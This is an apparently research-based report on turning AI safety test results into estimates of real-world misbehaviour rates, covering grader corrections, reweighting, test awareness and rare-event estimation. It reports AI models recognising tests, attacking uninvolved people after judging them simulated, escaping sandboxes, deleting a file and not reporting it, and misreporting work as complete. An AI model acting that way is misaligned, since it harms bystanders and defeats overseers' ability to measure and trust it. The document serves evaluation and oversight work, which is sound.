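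Ivanov also argues that it would be acceptable for models to always suspect a test, as long as they can't tell tests from real use. A model equally suspicious in both would show a behavior at the same rate in both, so the bias would disappear. But suspicion in real use can cause harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describe a model that attacked real people after reasoning that they were simulated. They advise testers to treat misbehavior as important evidence even when the model thinks its surroundings are fake.

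Hsu and Arnesen's findings suggest that testers should hide a test's purpose as well as the fact that it is a test. A model may recognize a long task with a single restriction in the middle as a test and still have little information about what the testers are looking for.

Testers can also leave the awareness in place and measure its effect by running both versions of a model with and without a sentence that states the test's purpose. If the sentence changes both models' rates by the same proportion, awareness is less likely to be distorting the comparison. If it changes one rate much more than the other, as with Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the ratio between their test rates isn't a safe guide to real use. This method can check the comparison but can't precisely correct it, because a model that is told about a test may react differently from one that works it out alone.

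A developer with production traffic can check more directly by finding real decisions that resemble those in the test and comparing how well the model handles the two. OpenAI has begun to track this gap in performance for its agent safety tests. The gap reflects every difference between the test and real use, so measuring it doesn't show how much comes from the model recognizing the test.

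## Turning a test result into an estimate of the deployment rate

Testers can correct statistically for an unrepresentative mix of prompts and for the grader's mistakes, two of the errors described so far. They can also use past releases to estimate how test rates relate to deployment rates, without identifying why the two differ. Each correction relies on an assumption that may not hold, and some corrections can make an accurate comparison wrong.

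### Reweighting by kind of prompt

A tester who knows how common each kind of prompt is in real use can measure the failure rate on each kind, then average the rates using the real shares as weights. In its study of personal guidance, for example, Anthropic sorted conversations into nine topics. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations and had a sycophancy rate of 25%, and spirituality had a rate of 38%. The overall rate was 9%, which would be the result if, say, spirituality made up 2% of the conversations and the other seven topics each had a rate of 6%. A test with equal numbers of conversations on all nine topics would then give 11.7%, and weighting the topics by their real shares would bring this back to 9%.

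This assumes that the test prompts of each kind are as hard as the real ones. Claude was sycophantic about twice as often when users pushed back as when they didn't. If the simulated users in a test always pushed back, the measured rate would be too high, and weighting by topic wouldn't fix it. The tester would have to sort conversations by topic, pushback, and anything else that affects the rate.

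The weights also have to be accurate. In the earlier example, the old model failed on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 40% of hard ones, and the new model failed on 0.5% and 10%. If hard prompts make up 1% of real use, the new model is worse. If they make up 2%, it is better, with a deployment failure rate of 0.69% against the old model's 0.90%. The two rates are equal when the share is about 1.3%, so a developer would need to know the share of hard prompts to within a fraction of a percentage point just to tell which model fails less often.

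Heavy reweighting wastes data. Suppose a test has 900 hard prompts and 100 ordinary ones, but 99% of real prompts are ordinary. The weighted result depends almost entirely on the 100 ordinary prompts, so it is about as precise as a result from 100 representative prompts.

Reweighting a test's results can't account for kinds of prompts that the test leaves out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares the wording of two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with about 9,000 real chatbot queries. On a common measure of text similarity, the harmful requests scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. Most of what people ask a chatbot has no counterpart in these sets, so reweighting them can't produce a deployment rate. The sets may still resemble real attackers' requests, but the study did not measure that.

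Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, show that reweighting can fail badly when the examples it needs are missing. They tried to judge new versions of a chatbot from responses an old version had written, giving more weight to those the new version was more likely to write. This put pairs of versions in the right order only 47% of the time, about chance, because the old version had rarely written the sort of response typical of the new one. When they generated new responses and scored those with a calibrated grader, they got 94% of pairs right.

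*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes publishing a benchmark score weighted by real use alongside the usual average. This would require scores for each task and data on how people use the models, and developers hold most of the usage data.

### Correcting for the grader

Let $q$ be the share of responses that the grader flags and $p$ the share that really show the behavior. The grader's sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of acceptable responses that it correctly passes. The flagged responses are a mixture of real failures and false alarms, so

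$$q = Se\,p + (1-Sp)(1-p).$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$p = \frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models used as graders.

OpenAI's deception monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses in representative conversations and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. OpenAI estimated the monitor's sensitivity at 84% but gave no specificity. The table shows the corrected rates for several possible specificities.

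| Assumed specificity | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | o3 rate divided by gpt-5-thinking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.7% | 2.5% | 2.3 |
| 99.5% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 2.7 |
| 99% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 98% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 28 |

If the monitor's specificity is 99%, o3's rate hardly changes, but the improvement grows from a factor of 2.3 to 3.5. False alarms add about one percentage point to both flagged rates, which is a much larger share of the lower one. Grading errors therefore affect the comparison more than they affect o3's rate here. The specificity can't be much below 98%, because false alarms alone would then exceed the 2.1% that the monitor flagged.

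Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. For a grader with 84% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the switch happens at a true rate of 5.9%. Most unwanted behaviors are much rarer than that in real use, so uncorrected estimates of the deployment rate will usually be too high, and improvements will look smaller than they are.

### Why precision doesn't carry over

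OpenAI also reported that the monitor had a precision of 81%, meaning that 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive. If the monitor's precision and sensitivity were the same for both models, multiplying each flagged rate by 81% and dividing by the sensitivity would give deception rates of 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking. The ratio between them would stay at 2.3.

But OpenAI measured the precision on a separate internal dataset, and precision depends on how common the behavior is. A monitor with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 99% has a precision of 99% if half the responses are deceptive, 80% if 4.6% are, and 53% if 1.3% are. Using one precision for both models therefore understates the difference between them.

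The reported precision is little help in estimating specificity unless we know what share of the conversations in the dataset were deceptive. If half were deceptive, a precision of 81% would imply a specificity of only about 80%, so the monitor would wrongly flag about a fifth of honest responses. That is inconsistent with the 2.1% it flagged in gpt-5-thinking's traffic. If about 5% were deceptive, the same precision would imply a specificity of about 99%, which would fit. The honest conversations in the dataset may also have been harder to judge than ordinary ones.

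Sensitivity and specificity don't depend directly on how common the behavior is, but they can change from one set of responses to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs labeled by people, the model had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. The researchers then corrected its results on 65,704 pairs. They list as a limitation that the correction assumes constant error rates across all of those pairs.

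### How many labels a correction needs

The specificity estimate in that study is based on 94 pairs, of which GPT-5.4 got three wrong, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. That much uncertainty is tolerable for a common outcome, but it makes the estimate useless for a behavior that the grader flags 2% of the time.

To measure a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.4 percentage points, people would have to label about 2,400 acceptable responses. Even then, gpt-5-thinking's corrected deception rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 1.8%. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between real failures and acceptable responses. Under that rule, people testing this monitor should label about 12 acceptable responses for every deceptive one.

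With too few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measures how often language models recommend products that aren't in a store's catalog. For one film catalog, the grader's specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The researchers kept the uncorrected rates as their main result.

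In that study, the people who labeled the responses could see the grader's verdict, which probably pulled their answers toward it. A correction based on such labels will treat the grader as more accurate than it is. People can also be wrong on their own. OpenAI's fact-checking grader for GPT-5 agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims, and OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers. A single agreement rate also can't be used in the formula, because it doesn't separate missed failures from false alarms.

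### One correction for two models

Labeling is expensive, so testers may want to measure a grader's errors once and use the result for every model. This can make a comparison between models less accurate than leaving the rates uncorrected. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each respond harmfully to half of the prompts, but the grader flags 46% of model A's responses and 60% of model B's. Correcting each model's rate with the grader's sensitivity and specificity on that model gives 50% for both. Correcting both rates with the average sensitivity and specificity gives 38% for A and 62% for B, which widens the false gap from 14 points to 23.

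*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem with real graders. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from a knowledge test with known answers, so the true difference in their accuracy was known. The grader in the table is Mistral Large, and positive numbers mean Gemma was more accurate.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in percentage points | Biology | Mathematics |
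|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Uncorrected grader | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −3.7 |

In biology, applying the same correction to both models made the better model appear 33 points worse, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. In mathematics, the shared correction doubled the error even though the grader's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two models.

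Fiedler traces the amplification to the formula's denominator, $Se+Sp-1$, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch between the models, and in biology the denominator was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. These results come from weak graders on tests of ability. For OpenAI's deception monitor, the denominator would be 0.83 if the monitor's specificity were 99%.

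When a behavior is rare, even a good grader can distort the comparison between two models if its specificity differs slightly between them. If the monitor's specificity was 99.5% for o3 and 98.5% for gpt-5-thinking, the corrected rates differ by a factor of 7. If those specificities were reversed, the rates differ by a factor of 2.1. gpt-5-thinking has the lower rate in both cases, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

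### Combining human and machine labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. A grader labels a large sample of responses, and people label a small random part of it. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = h + \lambda\,(q - q_h),$$

where $h$ is the share of the hand-labeled responses that people judged to be failures, $q_h$ is the share of those same responses that the grader flagged, and $q$ is the share that it flagged among the rest. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the machine labels count. It is 1 in the basic method and 0 if the tester relies on people alone.

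Suppose a grader flags 2.1% of 100,000 responses. People label another 5,000 and find failures in 1.6% of them. The grader flags 2.5% of the same 5,000, so this sample seems to contain slightly more failures than usual. The basic method subtracts the 0.4-point difference between the grader's two rates from the human estimate, which gives 1.2%.

A grader that is always too harsh adds about the same amount to $q$ and $q_h$, so the excess cancels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the grader is biased. A bad grader only makes the estimate less precise, and a tester can then choose a smaller $\lambda$.

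*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen correction. The table applies the paper's formulas to a monitor with a sensitivity of 84%, a specificity of 99% and a true failure rate of 1.3%. It assumes that the machine-graded sample is very large and that people label a random sample of the same size in each case.

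| Method | Variance compared with human labels alone |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.28 |
| Prediction-powered inference, basic | 0.91 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best $\lambda$ | 0.56 |

For this behavior, using the human labels to calculate the grader's error rates would give a worse estimate than ignoring the grader. Lee and colleagues similarly tested seven graders on human votes between chatbot answers and found none accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat human labels alone. The best version of prediction-powered inference saves nearly half of the labeling, but 5,000 labels would still leave a margin of about 0.24 percentage points around the 1.3%.

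The method assumes that the hand-labeled responses are a random sample of the responses whose failure rate the tester wants to know. Suppose people instead label a special set in which half of the responses are deceptive. The monitor flags 42.5% of that set, 7.5 points too few. Adding 7.5 points to the 2.1% it flagged in real traffic would give a deception rate of 9.6%, about seven times the true rate. The older Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 1.3%, as long as the monitor's error rates were the same in the labeled set and in real traffic, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it.

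Labels from a set of challenging prompts therefore can't be used for prediction-powered inference about deployment. People have to label each new model's responses to representative prompts. Reviewing the most suspicious responses first also breaks the sampling assumption, unless the tester accounts for how those responses were chosen. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of the method to AI evaluation assume a sampling scheme fixed in advance, and extends it to rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next.

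### Reporting corrected results

Landesberg and Narayan distinguish claims about how models rank from claims about each model's level, and propose a check for both. A tester learns how the grader's scores relate to trusted labels on one model, then collects a few trusted labels for every other model to see whether the relation still holds. If the average error for a model is clearly not zero, the tester should either recalibrate or decline to state a level for that model.

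The experiment used 4,961 prompts and five versions of a chatbot. The relation held for three of the other four versions and failed for one that was instructed to be unhelpful. Without calibration, the 95% confidence intervals missed the true value in all 50 repetitions, but with calibration they contained it about 95% of the time. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap grader can stand in for an expensive one. Standing in for human graders is harder.

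Fiedler recommends that every report say whether the scores are corrected, whether the same correction was applied to every model, and how accurate the grader is on each model, with confidence intervals. If the grader is poor or uneven, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for a method that gives a better answer. OpenAI's deception figures don't meet this standard because they don't include the grader's specificity, separate accuracy figures for the two models, or a confidence interval.

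### Fitting past test rates to past deployment rates

A developer with several past releases can fit a relation between their test rates and their deployment rates. This relation accounts for the effect of difficult prompts, and for the effect of test recognition if that effect is stable. OpenAI used the simplest version of this method when it divided the result of its gender bias test by ten. Williams and colleagues used a more flexible version to turn failure rates on challenging prompts into forecasts for GPT-5.4.

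For each behavior, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two rates,

$$\log d = \alpha\log t+\beta,$$

where $t$ is the test rate and $d$ the deployment rate. If the slope $\alpha$ is 1, the deployment rate is a fixed fraction of the test rate. If it is 0, the test rate carries no information about the deployment rate. If it is negative, more failures on the test go with fewer in real use.

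They fitted the two parameters to three earlier models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Two points determine a line, which leaves only one to check the fit. With so little data, a standard 95% confidence interval for the slope extends almost 13 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The slopes in the table are approximate and were calculated from the published rates.

| Behavior | Slope | Estimate for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses | Observed |
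|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 0.4 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.1 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Harassment | 0.4 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Help with violent crime | −0.6 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.4 | 6.6 | 12.3 |
| Sexual content | −1.0 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 0.2 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Help with nonviolent crime | 0.8 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | none | 0.1 | 4.6 |

Seven of the nine estimates are within a factor of about 2 of the actual deployment rates, even though some of the test rates were hundreds of times too high. This accuracy comes mostly from the past deployment rates, which give the fit an approximate starting point. The estimates have a median error of a factor of 1.9, while assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 gives a smaller median error, a factor of 1.4, on the same nine behaviors.

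The estimate for nonviolent crime was 16 times too low because GPT-5.4 did not fail on any of the test prompts. The lowest rate among the earlier models was 7.7%, so the line had to be extended far beyond the data. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Williams and colleagues counted zero failures as half a failure. With twice as many prompts and still no failures, the estimate would have been even lower. For extremism, every model had a test rate of zero, so there was nothing to fit a line to.

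For sexual content, the test correctly ranked GPT-5.4 as worse than GPT-5.2, but the fitted line predicted an improvement. GPT-5.4 failed on more of the test prompts, and its real rate rose from 88.7 to 110.2. Among the three earlier models, however, higher test rates had gone with lower real rates, so the line had a negative slope and forecast that the real rate would fall to 53.9.

More releases would make the slopes more reliable, but only if OpenAI kept the test, the grader and the product stable, and it has changed all three repeatedly. Fixing the slope at 1 would prevent reversals, but it would bring back the assumption that the test's proportional error is the same for every model.

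### Public conversations in place of private traffic

Both the fit and the replay of private traffic need data that only the developer has. Outside testers can try replaying public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll tested this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), using WildChat, a collection of 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published.

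Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five newer models rewrite the last reply. The models were o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A grader based on GPT-5 Thinking counted how often 19 types of unwanted behavior occurred, and the researchers compared the rates with estimates from real ChatGPT traffic.

There was little reason to expect close agreement. People who volunteer their conversations may avoid sensitive subjects, and the conversations were two to three years old. Two-thirds of them had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

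For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report a mean multiplicative error of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 when they replayed recent private traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would show a behavior less often, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across all five models, 95% of the estimated rates were within a factor of about 11 of the real ones. A tester could therefore use WildChat to tell a behavior that occurs once in a thousand responses from one that occurs once in a hundred thousand, but a single estimate could be badly wrong.

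Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models on each behavior, once by their WildChat rates and once by their deployment rates. The average rank correlation was 0.57. Because this compares models on one behavior at a time, it is evidence that old public conversations can reveal differences between new models. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking even appeared at about its deployment rate. But a correlation of 0.57 leaves many pairs of models in the wrong order. Some of these errors are probably due to noise, since a behavior with a rate of 4 in 100,000 would produce only about four failures per model.

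The errors were much larger for six behaviors involving agents and tools, such as lying about tools, promising to work in the background and misreporting work as complete. Sheahan and Carroll put the average multiplicative error for these at about 37 times that for the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with the modest averages above unless a few very large errors dominate it, so it is a poor guide to the typical error. The errors were larger because people in 2023 mostly chatted with these models, so WildChat contains few of the long tasks with tools in which such failures occur. As before, weighting can't fix this because the examples are missing.

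Outside testers face another handicap because developers rarely show them a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the mean error on deception and similar behaviors rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealing uncertainty, which a grader can hardly detect without seeing the uncertainty in the model's reasoning.

### Agreement with Petri

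Researchers can also use WildChat to compare models from different developers, who don't share their private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each response contained anything it considered misaligned. They gave it no list of behaviors to look for, because developers disagree about what a model should be allowed to do.

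Eleven of the ranked models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to draw out serious misbehavior, such as deception and undermining human oversight. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

This is surprising, because WildChat uses short, ordinary, outdated chats and Petri uses elaborate invented scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. The WildChat results may reflect a general tendency to behave safely that also governs how models act when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common failures, such as complying too readily or making things up, in which case neither ranking shows much about high-stakes behavior.

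Release dates may also explain part of the agreement. Scores on both methods improved over time, so two tests that mostly separated old models from new ones would rank models similarly even if they measured different things. Comparing models released close together would be a harder test, and the correlation of 0.57 on individual behaviors comes from five OpenAI models released within about a year.

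The grader may have favored OpenAI's models, which follow policies like its own. Replacing it with o3 reversed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Sheahan and Carroll had no real traffic for the other developers' models, so although the WildChat and Petri rankings agree, both could be wrong about how those models compare in actual use.

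## Rare and severe behavior that real use seldom shows

Some of the behaviors that worry testers most, such as sabotage or an attack on an outsider, almost never appear in ordinary conversations, so replaying those conversations yields few examples. Testers instead write scenarios that give the model an opportunity and an incentive to behave this way, and measure how often it does.

### Rates from invented scenarios

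In July 2026, a model that UK AISI was testing took unsanctioned action against real people who had nothing to do with the test. To see how common such behavior was, the institute wrote 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each gives the model a target it may attack and a record of failed attempts, then tests whether the model attacks an uninvolved third party instead of the permitted target. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to the third party in 60% of runs.

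A test rate of 60% is compatible with almost any deployment rate. Let $s$ be the share of real tasks that put a model in this kind of situation, and $c$ the share of those situations in which it attacks. If attacks arise in no other way, the deployment rate is

$$d = s\,c.$$

The test provides no information about $s$, the share of tasks that create such a situation. Suppose $c$ really is 60%. If one task in 1,000 creates such a situation, the model will attack in 60,000 of every 100 million tasks. If one task in ten million does, it will attack in 6 of every 100 million.

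Even $c$ depends on which scenarios the testers wrote. Testers can reweight ordinary prompts to match the mix in real use, but nobody has a population of real agents stuck on a hacking task from which to draw 100 typical cases. When Mythos 5 held back, the main reason that appeared in its reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. The rate would probably have been higher if the scenarios had contained fewer obstacles.

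The unknown $s$ cancels out of a comparison if it is the same for both models. A model that attacks half as often in the same situations will then attack half as often in deployment, however rare those situations are. This is the best case for the comparative view, because we can estimate the ratio of the two rates but not the rates themselves.

But agents partly create their own situations. A model that solves its task by permitted means never gets stuck, and a very persistent one may keep going until it finds something it shouldn't touch. UK AISI's scenarios begin after the permitted attempts have failed, so they compare $c$ and leave out $s$. If a new model attacks half as often when stuck but gets stuck twice as often, the scenarios would show an improvement even though it attacks just as often overall.

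### What a clean sample rules out

If a model fails at rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent responses is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so $3/n$ is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when none of the $n$ responses fails. A million replays without a failure therefore show only that the rate is probably below 3 in a million.

Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A million replays would have just under a 10% chance of showing it, but at a billion conversations a day it would happen about 100 times a day. Ruling out a rate above one in 10 million would take 30 million replays without a failure.

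With random samples of real use, a developer needs far more replies to tell which of two models shows a very rare behavior more often than to put an upper limit on the behavior's rate in one model. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a doubling from one failure in 10 million replies to two would take about 235 million replies from each model.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for the skew afterwards. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and nearly all cases come from 1% of conversations, a million replays drawn only from that 1% would contain about ten failures. The developer would then divide the measured rate by 100 to estimate the rate across all conversations. This requires knowing roughly where the failures occur. It also can't reveal a failure that depends on a new ability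 if nobody used the old model in a way that would bring it out.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A single response either shows a behavior or doesn't, but the chance that a given prompt produces the behavior can be any number from 0 to 1. A prompt that looks safe after one try may fail once in 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these chances to predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set:

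1. Sample 100 to 1,000 prompts and estimate each one's chance $p$ of producing the behavior.
2. Keep the ten prompts with the highest chances.
3. Convert each $p$ to $-\log(-\log p)$, and fit a straight line relating this score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as one prompt in 100,000, and convert the score back to a chance.

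Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a $10^{-6}$ chance of producing the behavior, and one in 1,000 has at least a $10^{-4}$ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to about 2.7 at 10,000 prompts and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce the behavior about once in 60 tries, compared with about once in 10,000 for the worst of the first 1,000.

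The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data. Extreme value theory makes this plausible but doesn't guarantee it. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones. This was true in the study because the researchers had a model generate up to 100,000 prompts, then split them into a small test set and a large "deployment" set.

Forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts came within a factor of 10 of the true highest chance 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. Most of these experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller experiment that looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in the response, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

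Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose which of two models would write the more effective attack prompts for a fixed budget. The choice was right in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. It was right in 79% of the cases where the true chances differed more than a hundredfold. The forecasts are usually good to within a factor of 10, which is too coarse to separate two similar options.

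### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Estimating a chance of one in 10,000 by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of responses to a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce that number with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model, in which harmful responses are more common, by changing its internal activity in a direction associated with such responses. They then sample from the unsafe version and weight each harmful response by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the unsafe version writes a response once in 100 tries and the original would write it once in a million, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

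The estimate is right on average if the unsafe version can produce everything that the original can. But if the two differ greatly, a few heavily weighted responses dominate and the estimate becomes erratic. The researchers therefore blend the unsafe version with the original, or switch to the original partway through a response. On five small open models, their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate chances of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, which outside testers rarely have for commercial models, and the grader's mistakes carry over into the estimates.

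Their results also show that which model is safer can depend on how many times people repeat a harmful request. With one response to each of 313 such requests, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both responded harmfully to 1.6%. With more responses, Llama looked safer until each request had about 1,000. With 10,000 responses to each request, Llama responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%.

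Rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor predictor of how often users will get harmful responses. Angell and colleagues could predict the worst case among unseen requests from a 30% sample, but they split 25 rewordings of each request at random. The sample therefore included other rewordings of nearly every "unseen" request, and real users' requests would be harder to predict.

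### Probabilities down to one in a billion

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much rarer events in a much simpler setting. Their models had only one to four layers, the "behavior" was producing one particular token (a word or piece of a word), and the inputs were random strings from a precisely defined distribution. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them by running about 4.3 billion inputs through the models, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model runs.

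One group of methods used importance sampling on the inputs, searching for strings that led to the target token and weighting them by how likely they were to occur. Another method, which needed no example of the event, split the model's internal activity on each input into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and combined every first part with every second part. That turned 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

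Importance sampling fails when the search finds no input that triggers the event, because the estimate is then zero. Wu and Hilton dealt with zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a real tester wouldn't know the true probabilities. They propose a new method and a way of scoring that can handle zeros. Their method was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but when underestimates counted for much more, the method that recombines internal activity could score better because it tends to overestimate.

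Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare events in commercial models using only the models' responses. They work in stages. If one response in ten passes a first threshold of severity, they generate more prompts like those that led to the passing responses, then find a higher threshold that one in ten of the new responses passes. Three such stages reach an event with a probability of one in 1,000. With as few as 200 responses, they could estimate how often a model such as GPT-5.4 produces an extremely long answer.

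But the method generates its prompts from random numbers using a second language model, and changing that model changes the probabilities. Eshra and colleagues call their results "controlled reference measures" and say that the results don't estimate how common the behavior is in deployment. They recommend using them to compare models under the same conditions, so even a very precise probability can serve only as a relative measure.

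### What realistic tools validate

With the simulated tools for coding agents described earlier, GPT-5.4 mistook 49.5% of simulated runs for real, up from 11.6% and about what guessing would give. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own sessions with these tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in OpenAI's real internal traffic.

These are good reasons to trust the simulation for typical coding sessions and fairly common misbehavior, but much weaker reasons to trust it for rare acts. If GPT-5.4 had been guessing in 99% of the sessions and had spotted the simulation every time in the remaining 1%, the share would also have been 49.5%. Serious misbehavior is even rarer, occurring in about 0.06% of tasks in OpenAI's replay of internal coding work with GPT-6 Astra. Those tasks may well be the hardest to simulate, since a model that does something drastic has usually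 departed from the recorded session.

Realistic simulated tools don't make an invented scenario realistic either. The sessions in this experiment were real work by OpenAI staff, and the simulator only had to fill in what the computer would have returned.

### Sandbox and cheating rates

Developers and outside testers still publish comparisons of severe behavior without a matching rate from real use. Help Net Security reported one such comparison in November 2026, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic tested the models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

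The drop from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be noise. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is negligible, and confirming it would take about 120,000 scenarios per model. None of the three figures estimates the rate in real use, where an unknown and presumably small share of sandboxes have a hole to exploit. The thirteenfold improvement would carry over to real use if both models met such holes equally often and neither behaved better in testing because it suspected a test. Suspicion could explain the entire drop only if it arose in at least 92% of Mythos 5.2's runs. That is a high rate, but UK AISI recorded 96% for this model in one of its own tests.

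Gray Swan, a security company that compares models from many developers, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The rates below come from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

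| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a single scenario can move it by up to 4 points. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others would score 0.8%. The 3.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could therefore come from one scenario on which the Claude models cheated often. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash would require differences on at least 16 scenarios. The list is good evidence that some models cheat much more than others in situations like these, but weak evidence about the order of the best few.

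Gray Swan has some advantages over a developer testing its own models. It has no model in the ranking, and it keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. But Gray Swan still chose the mix of 25 scenarios, so Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% cheating rate on them is not a good estimate of how often it cheats on its users' tasks.

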